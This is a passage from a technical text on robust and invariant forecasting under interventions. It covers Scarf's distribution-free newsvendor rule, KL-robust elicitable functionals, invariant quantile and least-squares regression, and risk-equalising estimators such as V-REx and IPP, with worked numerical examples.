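in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal variables in training, and $e$ is normal with mean 0, variance 3 and covariance 1 with each input. Here $\gamma = (0,1)$. The interventional distribution is $N(x_1,\,3\exp(2x_2))$. Given the training inputs, $e$ has mean $x_1 + x_2$ and variance 1, so the conditional distribution in the training data is

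$$N\big(x_1 + \exp(x_2)(x_1+x_2),\ \exp(2x_2)\big).$$

They compare these two forecasts under two kinds of intervention, each with a strength $t$ between 0 and 1. The mixing intervention replaces the inputs with $X_1 + tX_2$ and $tX_1 + X_2$. It changes their variances, their correlation and their dependence on the noise, but both means stay at 0. The other intervention is $do(X_1 = t,\ X_2 = -1.5 + t^2)$, which moves the input that governs the spread. The model implies these expected scores:

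| Score | Forecast | Mixing, $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=1$ | Do, $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Interventional | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 1.47 |
| | Conditional | 1.42 | 1.67 | 2.42 | 2.04 | 1.45 | 2.04 |
| CRPS | Interventional | 1.88 | 2.49 | 4.34 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| | Conditional | 0.93 | 1.56 | 4.81 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

At $t = 0$, mixing leaves the training data unchanged, and the conditional distribution is the best possible forecast. Its logarithmic score worsens as $1.42 + t^2$, and the interventional distribution scores better once $t$ exceeds about $0.74$. The interventional distribution's logarithmic score stays constant as $t$ grows, but its CRPS more than doubles.

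Henzi and colleagues plot all six scores against $t$. Under mixing, the interventional distribution has constant risk for the logarithmic score and SCRPS, while the conditional distribution gets worse under every score. Under the do-interventions, the interventional distribution always scores better than the conditional distribution, as strict propriety requires, but none of the six scores stays constant.

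### Why constant spread is the favourable case

Theorem 3 is about forecasts of a whole distribution, but its proof also shows that, in the same model, no strictly consistent loss gives the true mean or a true quantile constant risk as a point forecast. Suppose a loss that is strictly consistent for the mean gave $\mu^*$ the same risk $c$ under every do-intervention. For an outcome from $N(z,1)$, the forecast $z$ then has expected loss $c$, and the forecast 0 has a larger expected loss unless $z = 0$. If $z$ is drawn from $N(0,1)$, the outcome has distribution $N(0,2)$, so the forecast 0 has expected loss above $c$ for that distribution. But 0 is the mean of $N(0,2)$, so its expected loss must be $c$, a contradiction. For a quantile, the argument is the same with the quantile of $N(0,2)$ in place of 0.

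The contradiction does not arise for QLIKE under multiplicative noise, because the mean determines the spread and no intervention can change one without the other. It does not arise under additive noise either, because the spread never changes. Interventions then only shift the distribution of the outcome, and a mixture of differently shifted distributions has a larger variance than any one of them, so the mixture lies outside the set. Under additive noise, the interventional distribution also has constant risk under the CRPS and the logarithmic score. Forecasting that distribution requires knowing the entire distribution of $e$, however, whereas the robust forecast of the mean requires only that the noise have mean zero.

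## When the noise distribution itself changes

The additive noise model lets interventions move the inputs but keeps the distribution of $e$ fixed. In practice, whatever moves the inputs may also change the noise. For example, a hospital that starts admitting a new group of patients may have a few very long stays unlike any in its old records. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the noise distribution belongs to some set $\mathcal{N}$, and that an intervention may also change it to another member of $\mathcal{N}$.

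For an error-form loss, write

$$W(t) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(e-t)]$$

for the largest expected loss of someone who forecasts the noise with the constant $t$. The proof of Proposition 1 still works with $W$ in place of $r$. The forecast $\mu^* + t$ has error $e - t$, so its risk is at most $W(t)$ under every intervention, confounded or not. A forecast that lies $t$ above $\mu^*$ at some input $x$ has a worst-case risk of at least $W(t)$, because an intervention can set $X = x$ and choose the noise. If $W$ has a unique minimum at $d$, then $\mu^* + d$ is the unique minimax forecast. Its risk is no longer constant, and $W(d)$ is only a ceiling.

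### Only the mean and a bound on the variance

Let $\mathcal{N}$ contain every distribution with mean zero and variance at most $s^2$. The squared-error risk of $\mu^* + t$ is the noise variance plus $t^2$, so $W(t) = s^2 + t^2$ and the structural function remains minimax. Unlike in the location-scale model, the noise can have its largest variance at any input, so every departure from $\mu^*$ raises the worst-case risk.

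If the forecaster knows only that the mean lies between $-a$ and $a$, the worst-case risk is $s^2 + (a + |t|)^2$, which is still smallest at $t = 0$.

If the variance is exactly $s^2$ and only the shape of the distribution can change, the squared-error risk of $\mu^*$ is constant. Squared error and its multiples are the only error-form losses with this property. An expected loss that stays the same under every change of shape can depend only on the mean and the variance, so $\ell(u)$ must be a linear combination of $1$, $u$ and $u^2$. Since $\ell$ is zero at $u = 0$ and positive elsewhere, the constant and linear terms must be zero.

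For the worst case, squared error is less special. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}|e-t| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(e-t)^2]} \le \sqrt{s^2+t^2},$$

and noise that equals $t + \sqrt{s^2+t^2}$ or $t - \sqrt{s^2+t^2}$, with probabilities that make its mean zero, reaches the bound. The worst-case absolute error is therefore smallest at $t = 0$, and absolute error also leads to $\mu^*$. When we knew that the noise was a shifted exponential, absolute error put the forecast 0.31 too low for the mean. A forecaster who knows only the mean and variance has no reason to move the curve down rather than up.

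### Scarf's rule

Quantiles are different, because the mean and the variance do not determine them. Herbert Scarf solved this case in 1958 as a problem in inventory theory. A shop has to choose its stock before it knows the demand, and it knows only the mean and variance of demand. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give a modern account of his solution. ("Newsvendor" is the usual name for the shop, since nobody wants yesterday's paper.)

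We can write the pinball loss as

$$L_\alpha(t,y) = (1-\alpha)(t-y) + (y-t)_+ ,$$

so for noise with mean zero the expected loss is $(1-\alpha)\,t + \mathbb{E}[(e-t)_+]$. The positive part of a number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value. With the bound on $\mathbb{E}|e-t|$ from above, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(e-t)_+] \le \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{s^2+t^2} - t\right), \qquad W(t) = \tfrac12\sqrt{s^2+t^2} - \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)t .$$

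The derivative of $W$ is zero when $t/\sqrt{s^2+t^2} = 2\alpha - 1$. Solving for $t$ gives Scarf's rule,

$$t^* = \frac{s}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\right), \qquad W(t^*) = s\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)} .$$

Under the pinball loss, $\mu^* + t^*$ is therefore the unique minimax forecast. At level 0.9, the offset is $1.33s$ and the worst-case risk is $0.3s$. The offset is positive when $\alpha > 1/2$. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) gives the equivalent result for the shop, that Scarf's quantity exceeds the expected demand when a sale earns more than an unsold unit loses.

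The worst noise for this forecast at level 0.9 equals $3s$ with probability 0.1 and $-s/3$ with probability 0.9. Scarf's offset lies halfway between the two values. Every number between them is a 0.9-quantile of this noise and has the same pinball risk, $0.3s$. That is the minimum risk under this noise, and Scarf's forecast never exceeds it under any other noise. If the noise is $s$ or $-s$ with equal probability, the risk of Scarf's forecast is only about $0.13s$.

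A forecaster who assumed normal noise would add the normal quantile instead. For $s = 1$ the two choices compare as follows:

| Level | Scarf's offset | Normal quantile | Worst-case risk, Scarf | Worst-case risk, normal quantile | Risk under normal noise, Scarf | Risk under normal noise, normal quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.577 | 0.674 | 0.433 | 0.434 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| 0.9 | 1.333 | 1.282 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.1757 | 0.1755 |
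| 0.95 | 2.065 | 1.645 | 0.218 | 0.222 | 0.110 | 0.103 |
| 0.99 | 4.925 | 2.326 | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.049 | 0.027 |

At level 0.9 it hardly matters whether she uses the normal quantile or Scarf's forecast. At level 0.99 the normal quantile has a 27% higher worst-case risk than Scarf's forecast, but Scarf's forecast has nearly twice the normal quantile's risk if the noise is normal. Das and colleagues report that Scarf noticed the agreement for levels between 0.05 and 0.95, in an example where demand had mean 50 and variance 50. For that demand, Scarf's rule gives a stock of 59.4 at level 0.9 and 84.8 at level 0.99, while the normal distribution gives 59.1 and 66.4.

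Critics of the method object that demand never has just two possible values, so the shop protects itself against a fiction. Das and colleagues answer that the recommended quantity matters in practice, and that the same quantity is also optimal for a smooth distribution. The derivative of the worst-case value of $\mathbb{E}[(e-t)_+]$, plus 1, is

$$F^*(t) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{t}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\right),$$

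which is the distribution function of $s/\sqrt2$ times a Student's $t$ variable with two degrees of freedom. For every $t$, $W(t)$ equals the ordinary pinball risk under this single distribution, and Scarf's offset is its $\alpha$-quantile at every level. Its variance is infinite, although every distribution in $\mathcal{N}$ has a variance of at most $s^2$. A forecaster who guards against all noise with a limited variance therefore behaves as if she believed in noise with an unlimited one.

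This explains the large offsets at high levels. Das and colleagues generalize the result to a shop that knows the mean and the $k$th moment of demand, for any $k > 1$. At high levels, the robust stock is then optimal for a distribution whose tail roughly follows a power law with exponent $k$. When they mixed small amounts of a heavy-tailed distribution into exponential and lognormal demand, the robust stock did better at high levels than the stock that was optimal for the original distribution.

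### Outcomes that cannot be negative

Demand cannot be negative, but the two-point distribution sometimes includes a negative value. If the mean is $m$, its lower value is $m - s\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, which is negative when $\alpha < s^2/(m^2+s^2)$. Das and colleagues show that below this level the robust decision is to stock nothing. If the mean and standard deviation are both 50, the best stock jumps from 0 just below $\alpha = 0.5$ to 50 just above it.

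For a forecasting function, the mean $m$ is $\mu^*(x)$, which changes with the input. At level 0.9, the robust forecast is $\mu^*(x) + 1.33s$ where $\mu^*(x)$ exceeds $s/3$, and 0 where it is smaller. The offset from the mean is therefore no longer constant, even though the loss still depends only on the error.

### When the mean is uncertain too

Suppose the noise has standard deviation at most $s$ and a mean anywhere between $-a$ and $a$. For a given forecast, the worst-case pinball risk is a convex function of the mean, so the worst mean is always one of the two ends. The best forecast makes both ends equally bad, which gives

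$$t = (2\alpha-1)\sqrt{a^2 + \frac{s^2}{4\alpha(1-\alpha)}} .$$

When $a = 0$, this is Scarf's rule. At level 0.9 with $s = 1$, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the offset from 1.33 to 1.39 and the worst-case risk from 0.300 to 0.313.

The shop from the section on quantiles, which loses 9 euros per unit of unmet demand and 1 euro per leftover unit, now has to be careful about what it calls a loss. Its profit is 9 times the demand minus 10 times the pinball loss at level 0.9. Its total cost, if it counts 1 euro for each unit it stocks and 10 for each unit of unmet demand, is the demand plus 10 times the pinball loss. All three criteria favour the same stock when the distribution is known, and also when only its mean and variance are. When the mean is uncertain they disagree, because adding a function of the outcome changes the worst case. If mean demand lies between 45 and 55 and the standard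 deviation is at most 10, the best stock is

- 63.9 for the worst-case pinball loss;
- 58.3 for the worst-case profit, where the worst mean is 45;
- 68.3 for the worst-case cost, where the worst mean is 55.

*A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (Vega-Amaya and Luque-Vásquez, 2023) extends Scarf's rule to this situation with a formula that starts from the upper end of the interval for the mean. They state it for expected profit, but profit is lowest when demand is low, so the formula suits the cost criterion instead.

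### Distributions close to a baseline

A forecaster with plenty of data may have a good estimate of the noise distribution and merely distrust its details. Miao and Pesenti (2024), in *Robust Elicitable Functionals*, measure the distance from a baseline distribution $P$ to an alternative $Q$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)}\right],$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the two densities. It is zero when $Q = P$ and infinite if $Q$ allows outcomes that $P$ rules out. Moving a normal distribution by 0.45 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.1. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, their robust forecast minimizes the largest expected loss over all $Q$ with $D(Q\,\|\,P) \le \varepsilon$. They call the result a robust elicitable functional.

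The worst distribution for a given forecast $t$ has a simple form. It multiplies the baseline density by

$$\frac{e^{\eta L(t,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\eta L(t,Y)}]},$$

so it gives more probability to outcomes that cost the forecaster more. Raising $\eta$ increases both the expected loss and the divergence, so the worst case uses up the whole tolerance, and the equation $D = \varepsilon$ determines $\eta$. If some outcome with probability $p$ under the baseline has the largest loss, $\varepsilon$ must be below $\log(1/p)$. Beyond that, the worst distribution puts all its probability on this outcome.

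Miao and Pesenti prove that a robust forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and the loss is strictly convex and continuously differentiable in the forecast, with an integrable derivative. It is unique if, for every $v > 0$, a single forecast minimizes $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{vL(t,Y)}]$. To prove this, they differentiate the worst-case loss with respect to $t$. Small changes in the worst distribution have no first-order effect on this loss, so its derivative is the expected derivative of $L$ under that reweighted distribution. The derivative is zero at the minimum, so the robust forecast is the ordinary best forecast for the distribution that is worst for it.

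Within Patton's family, the loss is strictly convex in the forecast for every positive outcome only when $b$ lies between 1 and 2, so the theorem doesn't cover QLIKE. It also doesn't cover the pinball loss, which is linear on either side of a kink. The worst-case pinball loss still has a minimum whenever it is finite, because it is convex and grows without limit in both directions. Miao and Pesenti show that the worst-case pinball loss is finite for a normal baseline.

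The bounded-outcome requirement matters for squared error. Suppose the baseline is the shifted exponential noise from the earlier sections. Moving a probability $\delta$ to values near a large number $M$ creates a divergence of about $\delta M$ and adds about $\delta M^2$ to the expected squared error. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, we can take $\delta = \varepsilon/M$, which adds about $\varepsilon M$ to the error. Since $M$ can be as large as we like, every forecast has infinite worst-case risk, however small the tolerance.

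With standard normal noise and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst case for squared error at $t = 0$ is a normal distribution with variance 1.77. The best offset is still 0 by symmetry. For the pinball loss at level 0.9, the best offset rises from 1.28 to about 1.67. Its worst-case risk is 0.258, compared with 0.273 for an offset of 1.28. About 95% of the baseline noise lies below 1.67, compared with 90% under the distribution that is worst for this forecast.

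### Why the choice of consistent loss now matters

Under one known distribution, every loss that is strictly consistent for the mean leads to the same forecast. Once the distribution can vary, these losses can lead to different forecasts, because the worst distribution depends on the loss.

Let the outcome be 1 or 3 with equal probability under the baseline, so the mean is 2. Under squared error, a forecast of 2 has the same loss for both outcomes, so changing their probabilities does not alter its risk, and it is minimax. Under QLIKE, a forecast of 2 has a loss of 0.193 when the outcome is 1 and 0.095 when it is 3. The worst-case distribution therefore makes 1 more likely, and the robust forecast is below 2. The two losses are equal at 1.82, which is the robust forecast for every tolerance from 0.016 up to $\log 2$, where any probabilities for the two outcomes are allowed. The corresponding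 forecasts for other members of Patton's family are 1.91 for $b = 1$ and 2.08 for $b = 3$.

Miao and Pesenti compute the robust mean for the same family with tolerances up to 0.5. For a beta distribution symmetric around its mean of 0.5, the robust mean was below 0.5. It rose towards 0.5 as $b$ increased and fell as the tolerance increased. For an exponential distribution cut off at its 95% quantile, with mean 0.4, the robust mean was always above the baseline mean and increased with both $b$ and the tolerance. So being more cautious can move a forecast in either direction. By contrast, the usual worst-case approach in insurance reports the largest mean over the whole set, so it can only raise the forecast.

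Miao and Pesenti also show which properties of a loss carry over to the robust forecast. With an error-form loss, adding a constant to the outcome adds the same constant to the forecast, which is why we could treat the offset separately from $\mu^*$. With a homogeneous loss, multiplying the outcome by a positive constant multiplies the forecast by the same constant. Under multiplicative noise, the robust forecast is then a fixed multiple of the mean curve, but the multiple depends on $b$.

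### Shifts that preserve only a conditional quantile

Scarf's forecast is not the quantile of the true noise, because the class fixes the mean and lets the quantile move. Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, do the opposite. They study linear forecasts $\beta^\top x$ with $p$ inputs, the first of which is the constant 1. Only a subset $S^*$ of the inputs has a stable relation with the outcome, and the vector $\beta^*$ is zero outside this subset. With $e = y - \beta^{*\top}x$, their class contains every distribution of inputs and outcome for which

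- $P(e \le 0 \mid x_{S^*}) = \alpha$, so that $\beta^{*\top}x$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the outcome given the stable inputs;
- the expected pinball loss of $\beta^*$ given the stable inputs is at most $\sigma_e$;
- the mean square of each input is at most $\sigma_x^2$, where $\sigma_x \ge 1$.

The shape of the noise may change, and its spread may vary with the inputs. The inputs outside $S^*$ may depend on the noise in any way, and this dependence may differ between distributions.

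Proposition 2.1 of Fu and Jiang states that $\beta^*$ has the worst-case pinball risk $\sigma_e$ over this class, and that the worst-case risk of any other $\beta$ exceeds $\sigma_e$ by an amount between

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{96}\,\min\left\{\frac{\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2}{\sigma_e},\ \|\beta-\beta^*\|\right\} \quad\text{and}\quad \max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\sqrt{p}\,\sigma_x\,\|\beta-\beta^*\| ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length of a vector. The lower bound is positive unless $\beta = \beta^*$, so $\beta^*$ is the unique minimax choice. The risk of $\beta^*$ itself can be anything from zero to $\sigma_e$. The class limits the risk but does not make it constant, so a forecaster who sees it rise cannot conclude that the stable relation has broken down.

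The upper bound follows from the slope of the pinball loss. If we move a forecast by $d$, the loss changes by at most $\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,|d|$. Here $d = x^\top(\beta-\beta^*)$, and the average of $|d|$ is at most $\sqrt{p}\,\sigma_x\,\|\beta-\beta^*\|$.

A construction shows why no other forecast can do as well. Almost all of the noise lies next to zero, with a share $\alpha$ at or just below it and the rest just above. There is also a tiny probability of a positive value large enough to bring the expected loss of $\beta^*$ up to $\sigma_e$. Any forecast that differs from $\beta^{*\top}x$ by $d$ has nearly the same loss in the rare case and a higher loss in all others. Its risk is about $\sigma_e + (1-\alpha)d$ if it is too high and $\sigma_e + \alpha|d|$ if it is too low. Fixing every input at $1$ or $-1$, with signs that make $|d|$ as large as possible, gives an excess risk of at least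 $\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\|\beta-\beta^*\|$. At level 0.9 with $p = 2$, $\sigma_x = 1$, $\sigma_e = 0.1755$ and a coefficient error of length 0.1, the published bounds are 0.00005 and 0.127, and the construction raises the lower one to 0.01.

Noise this concentrated is unusual, and Fu and Jiang also treat noise whose density given the inputs never exceeds a limit $f_u$. The excess is then at most

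$$\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\sqrt{p}\,\sigma_x\,\big\|[\beta-\beta^*]_{\text{outside } S^*}\big\| + \tfrac12 f_u\,p\,\sigma_x^2\,\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2 .$$

For a forecast that uses only the stable inputs, the first term is zero, and halving the coefficient error divides the bound by four. This is because the expected pinball loss is flat at the quantile, and a bounded density keeps it from rising steeply nearby. Weight on an unstable input is more dangerous because that input may be correlated with the noise, so even a small weight can raise the risk in proportion to its size.

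### The counterpart for the mean

Fu and Jiang build on a result for squared error. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, consider all distributions in which $\beta^{*\top}x$ is the mean of the outcome given the stable inputs, the variance given these inputs is at most $\sigma^2$, and each input has a mean square of at most $\sigma^2$. The worst-case squared-error risk of $\beta^*$ is $\sigma^2$. For any other $\beta$, the excess is at least $\sigma^2\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2$ and at most

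$$\sigma^2p^2\,\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2 + 2\sigma^2p\,\big\|[\beta-\beta^*]_{\text{outside } S^*}\big\| .$$

The last term again comes from the unstable inputs. Expanding the squared error gives a product of the noise and the difference between the two forecasts. This product averages to zero for the stable inputs, because the noise has mean zero given them, but it may not for the unstable ones.

We can apply this to the earlier example, where the second input $Z$ is a noisy reading of $Y = X + e$. Let $X$ be the only stable input. In training, the forecast $(X+Z)/2$ has half the risk of the forecast $X$. With $\sigma^2 = 3$, the class contains the training distribution, but it also contains distributions in which $Z$ is high exactly when the outcome is low. In those distributions, the risk of $(X+Z)/2$ can reach 7.85. The risk of $X$ never exceeds 3 anywhere in the class.

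Both classes assume that no hidden confounder links the noise to the stable inputs. The worst-case results would still hold with such a link if the overall expected loss of the noise stayed within its limit, because the risk of $\beta^*$ depends only on that loss. The assumption matters when we have to find $\beta^*$ from data, which takes more than one environment. Fan and colleagues prove that for any $\beta$ that puts weight on an unstable input, if $\sigma^2$ is large enough, the class contains a distribution in which $\beta^\top x$ is exactly the conditional mean given all inputs. A forecaster with unlimited data from that environment alone would fit $\beta$ and see nothing wrong with it.

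## Estimating invariant forecasts from several environments

A forecaster with data from one environment often cannot tell the structural function from a curve that merely fits well there. With data from several environments, she can look for a forecast that has the same risk in all of them. The structural function is such a forecast under the additive noise model and an error-form loss.

In the running example, suppose a second environment adds an independent random amount with variance 3 to each input. The forecast $bx$ has squared-error risk $(1-b)^2 + 1.6(1-b) + 1$ in the first environment and $4(1-b)^2 + 1.6(1-b) + 1$ in the second. The two risks differ by $3(1-b)^2$, which is zero only at the structural slope, $b = 1$.

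### Average risk plus a penalty

Risks estimated from a sample are never exactly equal, so in practice she penalises their differences. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed an objective they call V-REx. Up to a rescaling of the penalty weight $\lambda$, it is

$$\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^E R_e(\mu) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\mu),\dots,R_E(\mu)\big),$$

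where $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$ and the variance runs over the $E$ environments. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training on the pooled data, with equal weight on each environment.

In the two-environment example, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, or $\tfrac94(1-b)^4$. The best slopes are:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.32 | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

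The penalty grows with the fourth power of the error in the slope, so it is almost flat near $b = 1$. Multiplying $\lambda$ by ten only about halves that error.

Krueger and colleagues motivate V-REx with a minimax problem. The forecaster minimises the largest weighted average of the training risks, where the weights sum to 1 but some may be negative. Suppose no weight may fall below $-2$. The worst case in the example then puts weight 3 on the second environment and $-2$ on the first, which gives

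$$10\,(1-b)^2 + 1.6\,(1-b) + 1.$$

This is the risk under an added shift of variance 9, three times what she has seen. The best slope is then 1.08, as calculated earlier. With non-negative weights, she would guard only against variances up to 3 and choose 1.2. In other models, negative weights can imply negative probabilities, so the weighted average may not be the risk under any real distribution. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable to train.

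DRIG, which Shen and colleagues developed for linear models, extrapolates similarly. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* describes its objective as the risk in an undisturbed environment plus $\gamma$ times the average excess risk in the others. In the example, $\gamma = 3$ again gives a slope of 1.08.

One extra environment is enough to estimate one slope, but models with more inputs need more variation. For a linear model with normal noise, Krueger and colleagues prove that if the environments fix each input at three different values, a model with equal squared-error risk in all of them must have the structural coefficients. If some coefficients are wrong, the proof looks at the most downstream input with a wrong coefficient. The risk is a quadratic function of the value at which an intervention fixes this input. A quadratic function takes the same value at no more than two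 points, so the risks under the three interventions cannot all be equal.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, replace the requirement of particular interventions with a condition on the covariances. With one input and a slope that is wrong by $d$, the condition says that only $d = 0$ may make

$$\mathrm{Var}_e(X)\,d^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_e(X, \text{noise})\,d$$

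equal in all environments and at most zero. This expression is the forecast's risk minus that of the structural function. In the first environment of the example it is $d^2 - 1.6d$, so every slope from 1 to 2.6 qualifies. The second environment leaves only the slope 1.

They also offer a more interpretable way to set the strength of the penalty. If future environments resemble the training environments, the forecaster can minimise a quantile of the risk across environments, such as the 0.9-quantile. When the risks are roughly normal, the 0.9-quantile is their mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. As the level approaches 1, the weight on the standard deviation grows without limit, and the forecast approaches the one with the smallest risk among those with equal risk in every environment. Eastwood and colleagues tested this on photographs of animals, using 243 cameras for training and 48 others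 for testing. At level 0.99, the average risk over the test cameras was 0.99, compared with 1.31 for ordinary training, and the 0.99-quantile of the risk was 3.44, compared with 4.99.

The evidence for equalising risks on benchmark data is mixed. On a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads in testing, V-REx classified 71.6% of the digits correctly and ordinary training 27.9%. However, the researchers tuned the methods on data from the test environment. Over five standard image collections, V-REx averaged 61.9% accuracy, ordinary training 63.3% and the quantile method 64.1%.

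### Invariant probabilistic prediction

V-REx needs the target forecast to have equal squared-error risk in all environments. When the spread of the noise depends on the inputs, this generally fails, but the logarithmic score and SCRPS can still have constant risk under some interventions. Henzi and colleagues therefore let the forecaster choose the score. Their estimator, invariant probabilistic prediction or IPP, minimises

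$$\sum_{e=1}^E \omega_e \hat R_e(\theta) + \lambda\,D\big(\hat R_1(\theta),\dots,\hat R_E(\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ contains the parameters of the forecast distribution, $\hat R_e$ is its average score in environment $e$, and the weights $\omega_e$ sum to 1. The function $D$ is zero when all the $\hat R_e$ are equal and positive otherwise. V-REx is the case with squared error, equal weights and the variance as $D$.

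To choose $\lambda$, Henzi and colleagues increase it until a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the risks are equal. They use a generalisation of Welch's $t$-test that allows the variance of the scores to differ between environments. A larger $\lambda$ never increases the differences between the estimated risks and never reduces the sum of those risks, so the smallest $\lambda$ that passes the test loses the least accuracy. With small samples, the test rarely rejects, so this rule can pick a penalty that is too weak to remove the effect of confounding.

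Their consistency theorem has three main conditions:

- exactly one parameter $\theta^*$ has the smallest risk among all parameters with equal risks;
- the number of observations grows in every environment;
- $\lambda$ grows without limit, but slowly enough that $\lambda$ times the estimation error in $D$ still vanishes.

The theorem also requires technical conditions, such as a bounded parameter space and a continuous score. For the variance penalty, $\lambda$ may grow as fast as $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest sample. Estimated risks have errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a penalty that grew faster than $\sqrt n$ would magnify sampling noise. The theorem guarantees convergence to $\theta^*$, but whether $\theta^*$ is the structural parameter depends on the environments.

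Henzi and colleagues simulated data with five confounded inputs and six environments, each with between 100 and 1,000 observations. Without a penalty, the estimated coefficients for the mean were biased. The bias shrank as the penalty weight $\lambda$ grew, but the total error rose again when $\lambda$ was too large. They also scored the forecasts on data from the training distribution and after four kinds of intervention. The unpenalised forecast did best on the training distribution, but IPP had the smaller maximum error.

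### Unequal noise

Equal-risk training goes wrong if the outcome is noisier in some environments than in others. A small linear model shows how:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2,$$

where the three noise terms are independent with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The input $X_1$ is a cause of the outcome and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues. Krueger and colleagues worked out which forecast has equal risk when one noise variance changes, and Eastwood and colleagues went through every combination.

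The forecast $\beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2$ has the squared-error risk

$$(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-\beta_2)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \beta_2^2\,\sigma_2^2 .$$

If only $\sigma_2^2$ differs between environments, equal risk requires $\beta_2 = 0$, and the risk is then smallest at $\beta_1 = 1$, which is the structural forecast. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ differs, equal risk requires $\beta_2 = 1$, and the risk is then smallest at $\beta_1 = 0$, so the forecast uses the effect and ignores the cause.

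Let $\sigma_1^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 2$, and let $\sigma_Y^2$ be 1 in one training environment and 4 in the other. The last two columns show what happens after a further change to one of the variances:

| Forecast | $\sigma_Y^2=1$ | $\sigma_Y^2=4$ | $\sigma_Y^2=25$ | $\sigma_Y^2=1$, $\sigma_2^2=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (structural) | 1 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| $X_2$ (equal risk) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
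| $0.44X_1+0.56X_2$ (pooled least squares) | 0.81 | 1.41 | 5.56 | 3.28 |

The equal-risk forecast is unsuitable for someone who wants the structural function or expects interventions on $X_2$. But if only $\sigma_Y^2$ changes, its risk stays at 2 while the structural forecast's risk can grow without limit, so it is the right choice for someone who expects only that change. Eastwood and colleagues make this point in defence of equal risks.

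If both $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ vary freely, no forecast has equal risk in every environment, but one may appear to when there are only two environments. For example, if the variances $(\sigma_Y^2, \sigma_2^2)$ are $(1,4)$ in one and $(4,1)$ in the other, the forecast $(X_1+X_2)/2$ has risk 1.25 in both. Its risk is 2 in a third environment where both variances are 4.

If only $\sigma_1^2$ differs between environments, every forecast with $\beta_1+\beta_2=1$ has the same risk in all of them. Among these forecasts, the one with weight $\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_2^2)$ on $X_2$ has the smallest risk. Eastwood and colleagues incorrectly state that the smallest risk comes from using only $X_1$ or only $X_2$, whichever involves less noise.

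Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on larger versions of the example. When the noise in the effects varied, the mean squared error of the estimated weights on the causes was about 0.001 in the simplest task. When the noise in the outcome varied, V-REx's error for the weights on the effects was 19.2 in the corresponding task, compared with 0.10 for the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which looks for one function that is optimal in every environment. Subtracting the variance of the outcome from each environment's risk did not solve this problem, and it raised the error in the first case from about 0.001 to 0.82. In the small model, this subtraction changes the structural forecast's risk from $\sigma_Y^2$ to $-\sigma_1^2$, which is constant only if the cause has the same variance in every environment.

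The loss determines which differences in the noise cause problems. Suppose the noise is normal in one hospital and Laplace in another, both with variance 1. The structural function has squared-error risk 1 in both, so V-REx can still work. Its pinball risk at the median is 0.399 in the first hospital and 0.354 in the second, so a penalty on differences in pinball risk would push the forecast away from the structural function. The logarithmic score has the same weakness, because its risk depends on both the shape and the spread of the noise.

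### Penalising the slope of the risk

The structural forecast $X_1$ has unequal risks in the table, but in each environment it is the best forecast that uses $X_1$ alone. Fan and colleagues build their estimator on this property. It minimises

$$\sum_e \omega_e\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq 0}\ \sum_e \omega_e\Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)\,X_j\big]\Big)^2 .$$

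The average product of the error and an input is zero when no small change in that input's coefficient would reduce the risk. The penalty ignores inputs with a zero coefficient, so it is zero if the other coefficients are the least squares solution for their inputs in every environment. A forecast that is always zero also has no penalty, but the first term rules it out.

With the numbers above, the least squares coefficients in the two training environments are:

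| Inputs used | $\sigma_Y^2=1$ | $\sigma_Y^2=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.50 | 0.71 |
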